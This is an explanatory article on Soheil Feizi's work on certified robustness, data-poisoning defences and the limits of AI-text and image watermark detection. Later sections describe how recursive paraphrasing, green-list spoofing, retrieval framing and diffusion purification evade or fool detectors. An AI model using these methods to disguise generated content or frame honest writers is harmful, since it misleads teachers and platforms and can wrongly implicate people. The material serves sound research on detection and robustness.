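# Soheil Feizi on certified robustness and the detection of AI-generated text

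## 2016 to 2022: proving that a classifier resists attack

Soheil Feizi is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, College Park, who works on the reliability of machine learning systems. He studied at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, earned his doctorate at MIT in 2016, and was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford before joining Maryland in 2018. He later founded a company, RELAI. From 2018, he and his students built classifiers with mathematical guarantees against attack. In 2023 they became more widely known for arguing that no detector can reliably recognize AI-generated text. Both projects rely on the fact that when two distributions overlap, no test can always tell which of them produced a given sample.

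### Adversarial examples and certificates

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a label. In the early 2010s researchers discovered that for almost any picture a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can compute a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network return a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Attackers usually find one by following the network's gradients, which show how to change each pixel value to raise the error.

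In adversarial training, the most successful practical defence, the developer attacks the network during training and adds the attacked pictures to the training set. A failed attack on such a network doesn't prove that it will resist others, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Feizi co-wrote a 2019 paper, led by Ali Shafahi, which argued that adversarial examples may be unavoidable for some problems.

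A certificate is a proof, for one model and one input, that the output stays the same under every attack of a stated kind, up to a stated size. Researchers often measure size with the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when each is treated as a point with one coordinate per pixel value. The certified radius is the largest size that the proof covers. Because a stable label can still be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen value.

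Early certificates depended on the internal structure of the network and did not scale to ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing overcame both limits by treating the network as a black box. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a provable defence. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact certified radius for Gaussian noise.

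### How randomized smoothing works

Take a trained network and a picture x. Make many copies of x, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of every copy, and run the network on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Let p1 be the probability of that label under the noise and p2 the probability of the runner-up. No change to x with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter the answer, where

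R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies as "cat" and 1% as "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is about 1.16. A change of length 1 could move one pixel value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each.

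The exact value of p1 is unknown for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by counting votes over a large sample, typically 100,000 noisy copies in the experiments of Feizi's group. The certifier then uses a lower confidence bound for p1 in the formula, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p1 is 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

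It works because the noisy copies of x form a cloud that overlaps with the same-shaped cloud around an attacked picture x′. If the two pictures are close, the clouds largely coincide, and a single noisy copy carries little information about which picture it came from. Total variation distance measures how much the clouds differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, it equals 2Φ(distance/2σ) − 1, where distance is measured between the two pictures. When that distance equals σ, the value is 0.38, so no label can gain or lose more than 38 percentage points of the vote, regardless of how the network works.

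That is already enough for a crude certificate. In the example, "cat" leads by 0.99 to 0.01, so it must stay ahead as long as the total variation distance is below 0.49, which holds for every change shorter than 0.66.

Cohen and colleagues raise the certified radius from 0.66 to 1.16 by searching for the worst possible network. Among all classifiers that return "cat" on 99% of the copies around x, they look for the one that returns it least often around x′. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best possible statistical test, shows that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Around x′, it returns "cat" with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − distance/σ). At a distance of σ, 99% can therefore fall no lower than 91%, whereas the crude argument allowed 61%. The certified radius is the distance at which this worst case reaches a tie. Nobody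 can justify a larger radius from p1 and p2 alone, because the worst-case classifier is consistent with everything the certifier has measured.

Earlier proofs used differential privacy and Rényi divergence and gave valid but smaller radii, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). In 2019 Alexander Levine, Sahil Singla and Feizi, and separately Hadi Salman and colleagues, published a more general result, that Φ⁻¹ of any smoothed score changes by at most the distance divided by σ.

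On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with a model that classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At radius 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. Increasing σ, which sets the amount of noise, allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy.

The guarantee also applies only to the procedure exactly as described. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine out of ten noisy copies. If 90% of the remaining copies get the same label, that label's share of all the copies may be only 9%, and using 0.9 in the formula can then certify a region in which the label changes.

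### The curse of dimensionality

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms. Many attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Both are ℓp norms, which define the size of a change with entries δ₁ to δ_d as (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 2 this is ordinary length, and as p grows it approaches the largest absolute value among the entries.

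Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, a paper from Feizi's group, showed that for p above 2 the hope mostly fails. Their theorem covers any noise that is independent and identically distributed across the d pixel values, symmetric around zero, continuous and of variance σ². If p1 is at least 1/2, the largest radius that anyone can certify from p1 and p2 satisfies

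r ≤ σ / (2√2 × d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2).

So the radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which for ℓ∞ means 1/√d.

The proof constructs one bad classifier, whose label depends only on the sum of all the pixel values. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so the sum's standard deviation is only σ√d. An attacker who raises every pixel value by ε shifts the sum by the full εd. A shift of the order of σ/√d per pixel value therefore moves the sum as far as the noise does, and the vote flips. The constants come from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. A certifier who knows only p1 and p2 cannot rule out this classifier, though a real network need not resemble it.

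Plain Gaussian smoothing already achieves the same rate. A change of ε in each of d values has length ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers any ℓ∞ change up to R/√d. The radius of 1.16 in the example becomes about 0.021 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images with d = 3,072, and about 0.003 on ImageNet, with d = 150,528. These are roughly five of the 255 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and less than one on ImageNet. With the same σ and vote shares, the theorem limits every other noise in its class to about 0.064 and 0.009, so another noise from that class could at best roughly triple these radii.

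The one loophole was that the network might find it easier to classify images under a different shape of noise, which would raise p1 and therefore the radius. Kumar and colleagues retrained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several noise shapes and found that p1 depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

Cohen and colleagues' paper already contained a more serious objection. Larger pictures tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat the same information, and if σ can grow in proportion to √d, the ℓ∞ radius stays constant. Experiments on shrunken copies of CIFAR-10 partly supported this, since certificates grew with resolution. But people use high-resolution images for tasks that need the resolution. The curse is real for the comparison that matters in practice, because the certified ℓ2 radius did not rise substantially from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at equal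 σ.

Later work has mostly avoided the theorem's limit by using more information than p1 and p2. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) attribute the limit to the certificates, not the smoothing. They prove that probing a classifier with several noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the best possible one without any loss of accuracy, but their general construction needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with d. Double sampling, described in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), adds only a second distribution and, under assumptions about the classifier, certifies an ℓ2 radius that grows as √d. That would be enough to cancel the curse of dimensionality for ℓ∞. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) enlarges the radius by taking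 into account how fast the underlying network's output can change.

Other groups changed the smoothing itself. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each picture into two smaller ones and smooth them separately. They start from a result of Wu and colleagues that extends the curse of dimensionality to ℓ2, though for Gaussian noise this has an effect only if σ shrinks as the picture grows. With two equal halves, their bound still falls as 1/√d, so the gain is a constant factor. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (a different method), choose σ separately for each input and raise certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with about 60% more computation. Both methods give useful gains in ℓ2, but the 2020 limit still applies to independent noise and certificates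 built on p1 and p2.

### Other attacks and other guarantees

Much of the group's remaining work covered attacks other than small changes to every pixel. In a sparse attack, the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. Levine and Feizi defended against this by having the network classify many versions of the image, each with most pixels hidden at random, and taking the most common answer. An altered pixel can then affect only the versions in which it is visible. On ImageNet, this certified the median test image against changes to 16 pixels, compared with one for the previous method. For patch attacks, in which the altered pixels form one block, they showed the network one band or block of the image at a time and counted how many of these views a patch can touch. This count needs no random sampling, so the certificate is exact.

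Wasserstein smoothing, also by Levine and Feizi, defends against attacks that move brightness between neighbouring pixels by adding the noise to those movements. Policy smoothing, by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, protects an agent that acts over many steps against an attacker who corrupts its observations and adapts along the way. It guarantees the agent a minimum total reward. Kumar and Tom Goldstein developed center smoothing without Feizi, extending the idea to outputs more complex than a label.

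Lipschitz-constrained networks don't need noise. If a network's output can never change by more than its input does, the margin between the top two scores gives a certificate that holds with certainty. It is hard to build layers that have this property and still learn well. Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolutions (2021) use the fact that the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so multiplying by it preserves length. These layers approximate the exponential with the first terms of its series.

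Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, list that design at 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 62.6% certified at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Their own network reaches 85.0% and 73.2%. On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters certifies 22.4% at radius 1, below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported for smoothing in 2019. But smoothing needs thousands of network runs per certificate, which *RRISE* (2026) tries to avoid by training a second network to predict the votes.

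Two other projects did not provide certificates. Cassidy Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed measuring the size of an attack by a neural network's estimate of how different the original and altered pictures look to a person. They trained classifiers against attacks limited by this measure, hoping the classifiers would also resist attacks absent from training. Salient ImageNet (2022), by Singla and Feizi, studied errors that occur without an attacker. People judged whether the visual features behind a network's answers belonged to the object itself or to its surroundings. Features of the surroundings are spurious, meaning that they appear with the label in the training data and mislead the network when they appear without it. Singla developed Barlow, a related tool for tracing a network's failures to visual features, with researchers at Microsoft and without Feizi.

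### Poisoned training data

The work described so far assumes that the training data are sound. Large training sets come from websites and users, and an attacker who can add samples to them can influence how the trained model behaves. This attack is called data poisoning. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave what they describe as the first certificate for individual predictions against general poisoning, in which the attacker may insert or delete any samples, up to a fixed number.

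The method adapts the idea of hiding most of a picture by hiding most of the training set from each model instead. A fixed rule, in practice the sum of a picture's pixel values, assigns each training sample to one of k disjoint partitions. The developer trains one model on each partition, and the k models vote at test time. The rule depends only on the sample itself, so inserting one sample alters one partition and changes at most one model's vote. A changed vote cuts the lead by at most two, which happens when it moves from the leader to the runner-up. A lead of 90 votes therefore survives any 44 insertions. With 45, the attacker can force a tie, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. Altering an existing sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion and can affect two partitions.

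The proof uses no sampling, so the guarantee is certain. The method's weakness is that each model sees only a small part of the data, which limits how much it can learn. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, 3,000 models trained on an average of 20 images each were right only about half the time individually, but their vote was right on 93% of test images. Half of all test images had certificates against 509 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset with 50,000 training images, 50 models reached 70% accuracy and certified half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 models, the median certificate fell to five and accuracy to 56%. When the attacker can change labels but not pictures, every model can learn from all the pictures without their labels, and the same voting scheme withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy.

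Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, improved on Deep Partition Aggregation by letting the training sets overlap. They split the data into kd small pieces and give each piece to d of kd models, so each model still trains on 1/k of the data on average. A poisoned sample now reaches d models, but these make up the same share of the vote as before. Some of them may already have been voting against the leading class, so the attacker gains less from changing their votes. The proof can take this into account, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation has to assume the worst case for every sample. The share of certified test images rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10, but the method requires training d times as many models.

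The same three authors conjectured a limit on further gains in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). According to the conjecture, if the most efficient learner needs n clean samples to classify a given test input correctly, no defence with a training set of N samples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if one sample in n is poisoned, a learner that draws n samples should expect to draw a poisoned one. They proved the conjecture for three simplified problems, including one in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution.

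Their more general argument also uses total variation distance. Suppose two possible data distributions, U and V, require different labels on the test input, and let δ be the total variation distance between them. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ clean samples to tell U from V. By altering δN samples on average, an attacker can make a training set of N samples drawn from U indistinguishable from one drawn from V. Overlap between the distributions helps the attacker here because the classifier has to distinguish them, whereas in randomized smoothing it protects the classifier because the attacker cannot separate them.

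If the conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is already optimal up to a constant, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible, and the way to build a stronger defence is to use models that need fewer examples. In a test of this idea, only the data augmentation was changed, meaning the altered copies of training images that help a model learn from few examples. Certified robustness doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on a set of German traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

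Scale remains a problem. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran the method on ImageNet at reduced resolution and found that 16 narrow models took less time to train than a single wide model (2.9 hours versus 5.3). But with 16 votes, the method can certify robustness to at most eight insertions in a training set of 1.28 million images.

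## 2023: the claim that AI-generated text cannot be reliably detected, and the replies

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Feizi posted *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* with Sadasivan, Kumar and two other co-authors. They attacked the main kinds of detector and proved a theorem about the best possible detector. They revised the paper until a journal published it in 2025. The experimental figures below come from the final version, which includes models that did not exist in March 2023.

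### Four kinds of detector

A trained detector is a neural network that has learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing. OpenAI released two of these in 2019 for its GPT-2 model. A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model and computes a statistic, such as the probability the model assigns to the words. DetectGPT, a well-known example, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether they lower its probability, because a model's own output tends to be more probable than slightly altered versions of it.

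The other two kinds need the cooperation of the company that runs the model. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed retrieval, in which the company stores everything its model generates and searches these records for a match to the suspect text. In watermarking, the company hides a statistical pattern in the text as the model generates it.

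Feizi's group mainly attacked the watermark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a score. A secret function of the previous token selects a random part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as the "green list", and the model adds a small bonus to the scores of green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but green tokens become more common than chance would make them. The detector needs only the secret function, not the model. It counts the green tokens and computes

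z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary. In 300 tokens of human text with γ = 1/4, about 75 are green by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.5. A threshold of z = 4 therefore flags any such passage with at least 105 green tokens, or 35%.

Every detector gives a text a score and labels it AI-generated if the score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of AI texts above it. AUROC covers all thresholds at once by measuring the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. In one of the group's tests, rewriting the AI text lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's larger trained detector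 only from 0.998 to 0.945, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 95.6% to 47.9%. Even a 1% false positive rate would lead a teacher checking 300 honest essays to make about three false accusations.

### Evasion by paraphrasing

Sadasivan and colleagues took 1,000 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories. They gave the first 300 or so tokens of each article to a language model, which wrote about 300 more, and used the article's own next 300 tokens as the human comparison. The models, small even for 2023, were Meta's OPT with 1.3 or 13 billion parameters and a GPT-2 with 355 million. A second model, without a watermark, then rewrote the AI passages. In recursive paraphrasing, it also rewrote its own output, for up to five rounds in total.

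At a 1% false positive rate, the watermark's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one rewrite by DIPPER, a paraphraser that Krishna and colleagues had trained for their own attacks, or to 54.6% when the chat model LLaMA-2-7B did the rewriting. The rate was below 50% after two rounds and below 20% after five.

DetectGPT did worse. On GPT-2 text, a single rewrite by a much smaller paraphraser cut its AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. OpenAI's larger trained detector caught 100% of the same passages before the rewrite and about 92% afterwards. The group suspected that this detector had an advantage because its training data included human texts like those in the test. On another dataset, of articles on subjects such as cybersecurity and marketing, it caught less than 1% of GPT-2's text before any rewriting. Retrieval recognized almost every passage after one round of rewriting and about 60%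 after five.

The group also ran several detectors on text from Llama-2-13B, with a smaller Llama model as the paraphraser. The watermark in this test was a different one, which leaves the average distribution of words unchanged. These are the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate:

| Detector | No rewrite | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 98.8% | 53.2% | 26.4% |
| Zero-shot: probability of the text | 99.2% | 65.2% | 47.6% |
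| Zero-shot: best DetectGPT variant | 61.2% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Trained: OpenAI's larger detector | 64.8% | 60.0% | 52.4% |

The attack lowers the quality of the text. Paid raters compared rewritten versions of 20 passages with the originals. Over all five rounds, they gave 70% of DIPPER's versions one of the top two marks out of five for preserving the content, and 89% for grammar and general quality. But detection rates were lowest in the last round, when 61% of versions got one of the top two marks for content, and raters found that another 18% kept the topic but lost most of the information. Even the second-highest mark allows errors in minor facts. In one published example, an operation on a patient's appendix became the removal of "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths". A spammer may not care about such errors, but a student would have to check the result.

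### Spoofing

Spoofing makes a detector mistake human writing for AI-generated text. The group studied a watermarked model's output to work out part of its green lists, then wrote sentences by hand that favoured green words. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so it almost always rated the human sentences as more likely to be AI-generated than real AI text. An attacker could use this to make offensive writing look as if it came from a particular company's model.

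Retrieval-based detection is easier to use against an innocent person. If a teacher asks the model to paraphrase a student's honest essay, the company stores the paraphrase, and the detector then matches the original essay to it. The attack worked every time in the group's experiments.

The group tested zero-shot and trained detectors more crudely, by putting a human text that a detector already scored as AI-like in front of other human texts. With the threshold set to catch 90% of AI text, DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, while the rate for OpenAI's larger detector stayed at zero.

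### The theorem

A developer whose detector fails such tests can always hope to build a better one. The theorem limits all of them. A detector with a fixed threshold divides the set of all possible texts into those it flags and those it doesn't. The shares of AI texts and human texts that fall in the flagged set can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, so

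detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Now plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve. The inequality keeps the curve below a line that starts at height TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The region above that line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals

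AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. If TV is 0.2, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate, or have an AUROC above 0.68. To catch 90% at that rate, TV has to be at least 0.89. The crude certificate in randomized smoothing uses the same inequality.

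### Do better models write more like people?

The proof is correct, but it does not establish how large TV is for real text. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the further assumption that TV shrinks as language models improve. Nobody can measure TV directly for passages of ordinary length because there are too many possible passages. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and offered two indirect tests.

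In the first, they generated three-token sequences from a known random process and trained small neural networks to imitate it. The larger networks imitated it more closely. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the group trained these networks only to match the distribution it then compared them with, whereas developers also train chatbots to be helpful.

For the second test, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with a symbol for its group, and compared GPT-2's output with human-written web pages. The estimated TV fell steadily from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. But merging tokens can make quite different texts look identical and can't add differences, so even a perfect measurement of this kind would give only a lower bound on the true TV. That bound could fall while the true TV stayed close to 1.

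In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues disputed this assumption. They pointed out that standard training makes a model's word choices more predictable than a person's, and that companies want clear, polished text rather than an imitation of a randomly chosen human.

A watermark also deliberately increases TV, and Feizi's group accepts that the limit on AUROC can then be close to 1. They responded by applying the inequality to paraphrases of a single passage, comparing those a paraphrasing model produces with those people produce. If the TV between the two is small, either the model removes the watermark or the detector also flags many of the human paraphrases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied that nobody had demonstrated a model that paraphrases so much like people.

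They also thought TV was the wrong measure. A model that runs with a fixed random seed gives one answer to each prompt, so its TV from human writing is almost 1, but its text is no easier to detect for someone who doesn't know the seed. In their view, ordinary detectors fail because nobody can describe mathematically how human and AI text differ, and watermarks work because they add a difference that follows a simple rule. Feizi's group responded with a second theorem, for detectors that run in a reasonable time. To such a detector, a model with a good pseudorandom number generator is practically the same as a truly random one, so the original limit still applies with a negligible correction. This answers the fixed-seed example but not the broader objection, because a high TV only means that some detector could work, and developers still have to find it.

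### More text, better detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the inequality but applied it to many samples together. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. The total variation distance between many posts by a model and many posts by a person is larger than between single posts. If the posts are independent and the two distributions are not identical, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows.

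Suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 60%. After one toss, the TV between them is 0.1, and the theorem limits AUROC to about 0.60. After 100 independent tosses, TV is about 0.68 and the limit is about 0.95. After 400, TV is about 0.95 and the limit is about 0.999. TV rises because the expected gap in the number of heads grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number. In Chakraborty and colleagues' general result, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is measured on a single sample, so halving it quadruples the amount of text needed.

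Sentences in an essay are not independent samples, because they share a subject and an author and each depends on the ones before it. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples, which require more text, but they had to assume a particular form of dependence. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that a teacher can't ask a student to write several essays for one assignment, and that a bot may post short messages that a person has partly written. The two theorems are compatible, since TV in the original theorem can refer to texts of any length. The two groups differ in how much text they expect a detector to have.

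Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments support the general trend. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Existing detectors improved from about 0.5 to 0.9 as passages grew longer, and they still improved with length after paraphrasing, though from a lower level. A less convincing result is that the estimated AUROC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 to 0.97 as the unit of comparison grew from single words to six-word sequences. In a sample of 500 human and 500 AI passages, most six-word sequences probably occur only once, so the two sets would hardly overlap even if the same person had written both.

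### Watermarks and retrieval under pressure

Longer text makes a watermark easier to detect in the same way. If a rewrite leaves 35% of the tokens green instead of the 25% expected by chance, z reaches 4 after 300 tokens. If it leaves 30%, z reaches 4 after 1,200. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and DIPPER rewrite watermarked text from LLaMA-7B, and the AUROC stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. They also paid 14 graduate students to reword passages by hand, with prizes for those who best removed the watermark while keeping the meaning. The students weakened the watermark more than either model did, but the detector still recognized their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

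These tests show that an attack that works on a short news item may fail on a long essay. They used a single rewrite, so they don't refute the results for five rounds of rewriting on 300-token passages. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can also have a low detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

Much of this argument took place within the University of Maryland, where Kirchenbauer and Chakraborty also worked. Tom Goldstein, an author of both watermark papers, had written a 2022 paper on certified accuracy with Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Feizi.

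Krishna and colleagues, who were mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote that retrieval contradicts the impossibility result because it works no matter how human the text looks. They tested it on two databases, each containing 15 million AI-generated passages. At a 1% false positive rate, retrieval caught 97.3% of the paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia.

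Detection by retrieval doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares human writing with everything the model might write. A company that stores its model's outputs can compare human writing with the much smaller set of texts the model did write, and the total variation distance is then much larger. This advantage shrinks as the database grows, since a human text is more likely to resemble something in it. On the Wikipedia passages, detection fell from 90.0% to 80.4% as the database grew from one million to 15 million entries, and a popular chatbot may answer millions of queries a day. The company also has to keep its users' conversations, and it can't store the output of open models that people run themselves. Krishna and colleagues had dismissed repeated paraphrasing because they expected the text to drift too far from its original meaning, but the ratings after five rounds only partly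 support that expectation.

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved a separate impossibility result without assuming that AI text resembles human text. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. Their proof that strong watermarks are impossible assumes that the attacker can judge the quality of a text, and can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and eventually lead from one good answer to any other. The attacker keeps making these changes, discarding those that lower the quality, until the text is in effect a random good answer unrelated to the watermark's secret key. The detector then flags it no more often than its false positive rate allows.

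This attack is allowed to change the text's meaning, so it is less restricted than paraphrasing. A cheating student, for example, only needs an essay that earns the same grade. In a test on text from Llama-2-7B, the attack reduced the average z-score of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred the originals only slightly. The assumption that small changes can lead to every good essay in a reasonable time is hard to verify, but the assumption about judging quality becomes easier to satisfy as models improve. Zhang and colleagues still see a use for weak watermarks, which survive copying and light editing. These can help developers keep AI text out of training data, and they make cheating take more work.

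### From impossibility result to stress test

In the 2023 abstract, Sadasivan, Feizi and their colleagues wrote that against a sufficiently advanced model, even the best possible detector might be only "marginally better than a random classifier". They dropped this sentence from the journal version and added a subtitle, *Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks*. The new abstract puts the experiments first, reports that detectors vary in their sensitivity to the attacks, and mentions the slight loss of text quality. The theorem is the same, but they now present it as a source of "insights into the fundamental challenges of reliable detection". They say only as a hypothesis that detection gets harder as models improve, and they accept that watermarks could be more reliable for longer texts.

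## 2023 to 2024: image watermarks, language model safety and public warnings

In autumn 2023, Feizi's group turned from text to images. Google had just released a test version of SynthID, which hides a watermark in the pixels of an AI-generated image, and other large companies had promised similar tools. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) used Gaussian noise, which protects classifiers in randomized smoothing, to remove watermarks. They presented the work in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

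### Washing out a watermark

In diffusion purification, the attacker adds enough noise to a watermarked image to obscure the watermark, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators. The restored image looks much like the original, but the faint watermark is usually gone. Nie and colleagues proposed the procedure in 2022 as a defence, to remove adversarial changes from images.

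A setting t between 0 and 1 controls the strength of the attack. It fixes a number ᾱ, which falls from 1 to 0 as t rises. The noisy picture is √ᾱ times the original plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(1 − ᾱ). Saberi and colleagues proved that once marked and unmarked images have both gone through this process, every detector satisfies

evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf(√ᾱ·W / (2√2·√(1 − ᾱ))).

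The evasion error is the share of watermarked images that the detector misses, and the paper calls the false positive rate the spoofing error. For a detector that guesses at random, the two errors sum to 1. W, the Wasserstein distance between marked and unmarked images, is the smallest average ℓ2 distance that can be achieved by pairing the images in one set with those in the other. The Gauss error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from 0.

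The erf term is the Gaussian overlap formula from randomized smoothing in another notation. It equals 2Φ(s/2) − 1, where s = √ᾱ·W/√(1 − ᾱ) is the scaled distance between marked and unmarked images, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If s is 1, the two error rates sum to at least 0.62, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate must miss at least 61% of the watermarked images. If s is 4, they need only sum to 0.05, which hardly constrains a detector.

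The proof of the bound starts with one matched pair of images, for which the overlap formula limits how well anyone can tell the noisy versions apart. The formula is concave in the distance between the images, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance, W. No processing of the noisy images can increase the total variation distance between their distributions, so denoising can't help the detector and the bound holds for any denoiser. A better denoiser lets the attacker add more noise and still end up with a usable image.

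### Subtle and strong watermarks

Saberi and colleagues tested the attack on 100 ImageNet photographs and their watermarked versions. The table's second column gives the average ℓ2 distance between the two versions of a picture, and the others give the detector's AUROC after attacks of increasing strength.

| Watermark | Distance | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0.579 |
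| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.539 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.876 | 0.644 | 0.568 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.781 |
| TreeRing | 117.58 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

At t = 0.2, the AUROC was below 0.65 for all four subtle watermarks in the table and for a fifth watermark, MBRS. The paper's abstract calls the changes to the pictures minimal, which understates them. The root-mean-square change at t = 0.2 was about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, whereas the subtle watermarks change a picture by two to four.

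The theorem explains less of this damage than it seems to. If the noise schedule that the paper uses to illustrate the bound is spread over the usual 1,000 steps, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, RivaGAN's distance of 4.19 is about six standard deviations of the noise at t = 0.2. The guaranteed errors then sum to roughly 0.002. The guarantee could be stronger, since 4.19 is only an upper limit on W. But with that figure, the guaranteed sum doesn't reach 0.35 until t = 0.5, and Saberi and colleagues already consider t = 0.3 too destructive for some purposes. Most of the observed damage probably comes from the denoiser, which redraws fine detail but isn't designed to redraw the mark. If so, a better detector might recover some of what these detectors lost.

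Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara and Carnegie Mellon had published a similar proof in August 2023. They couldn't remove StegaStamp or TreeRing and suggested such methods as the more reliable choice. TreeRing, which Yuxin Wen, Tom Goldstein and two colleagues developed at Maryland, puts its pattern into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, so the whole picture comes out differently. A viewer sees only an ordinary picture, although some news reports called watermarks of this type visible. For TreeRing, W is too large for the bound to be useful.

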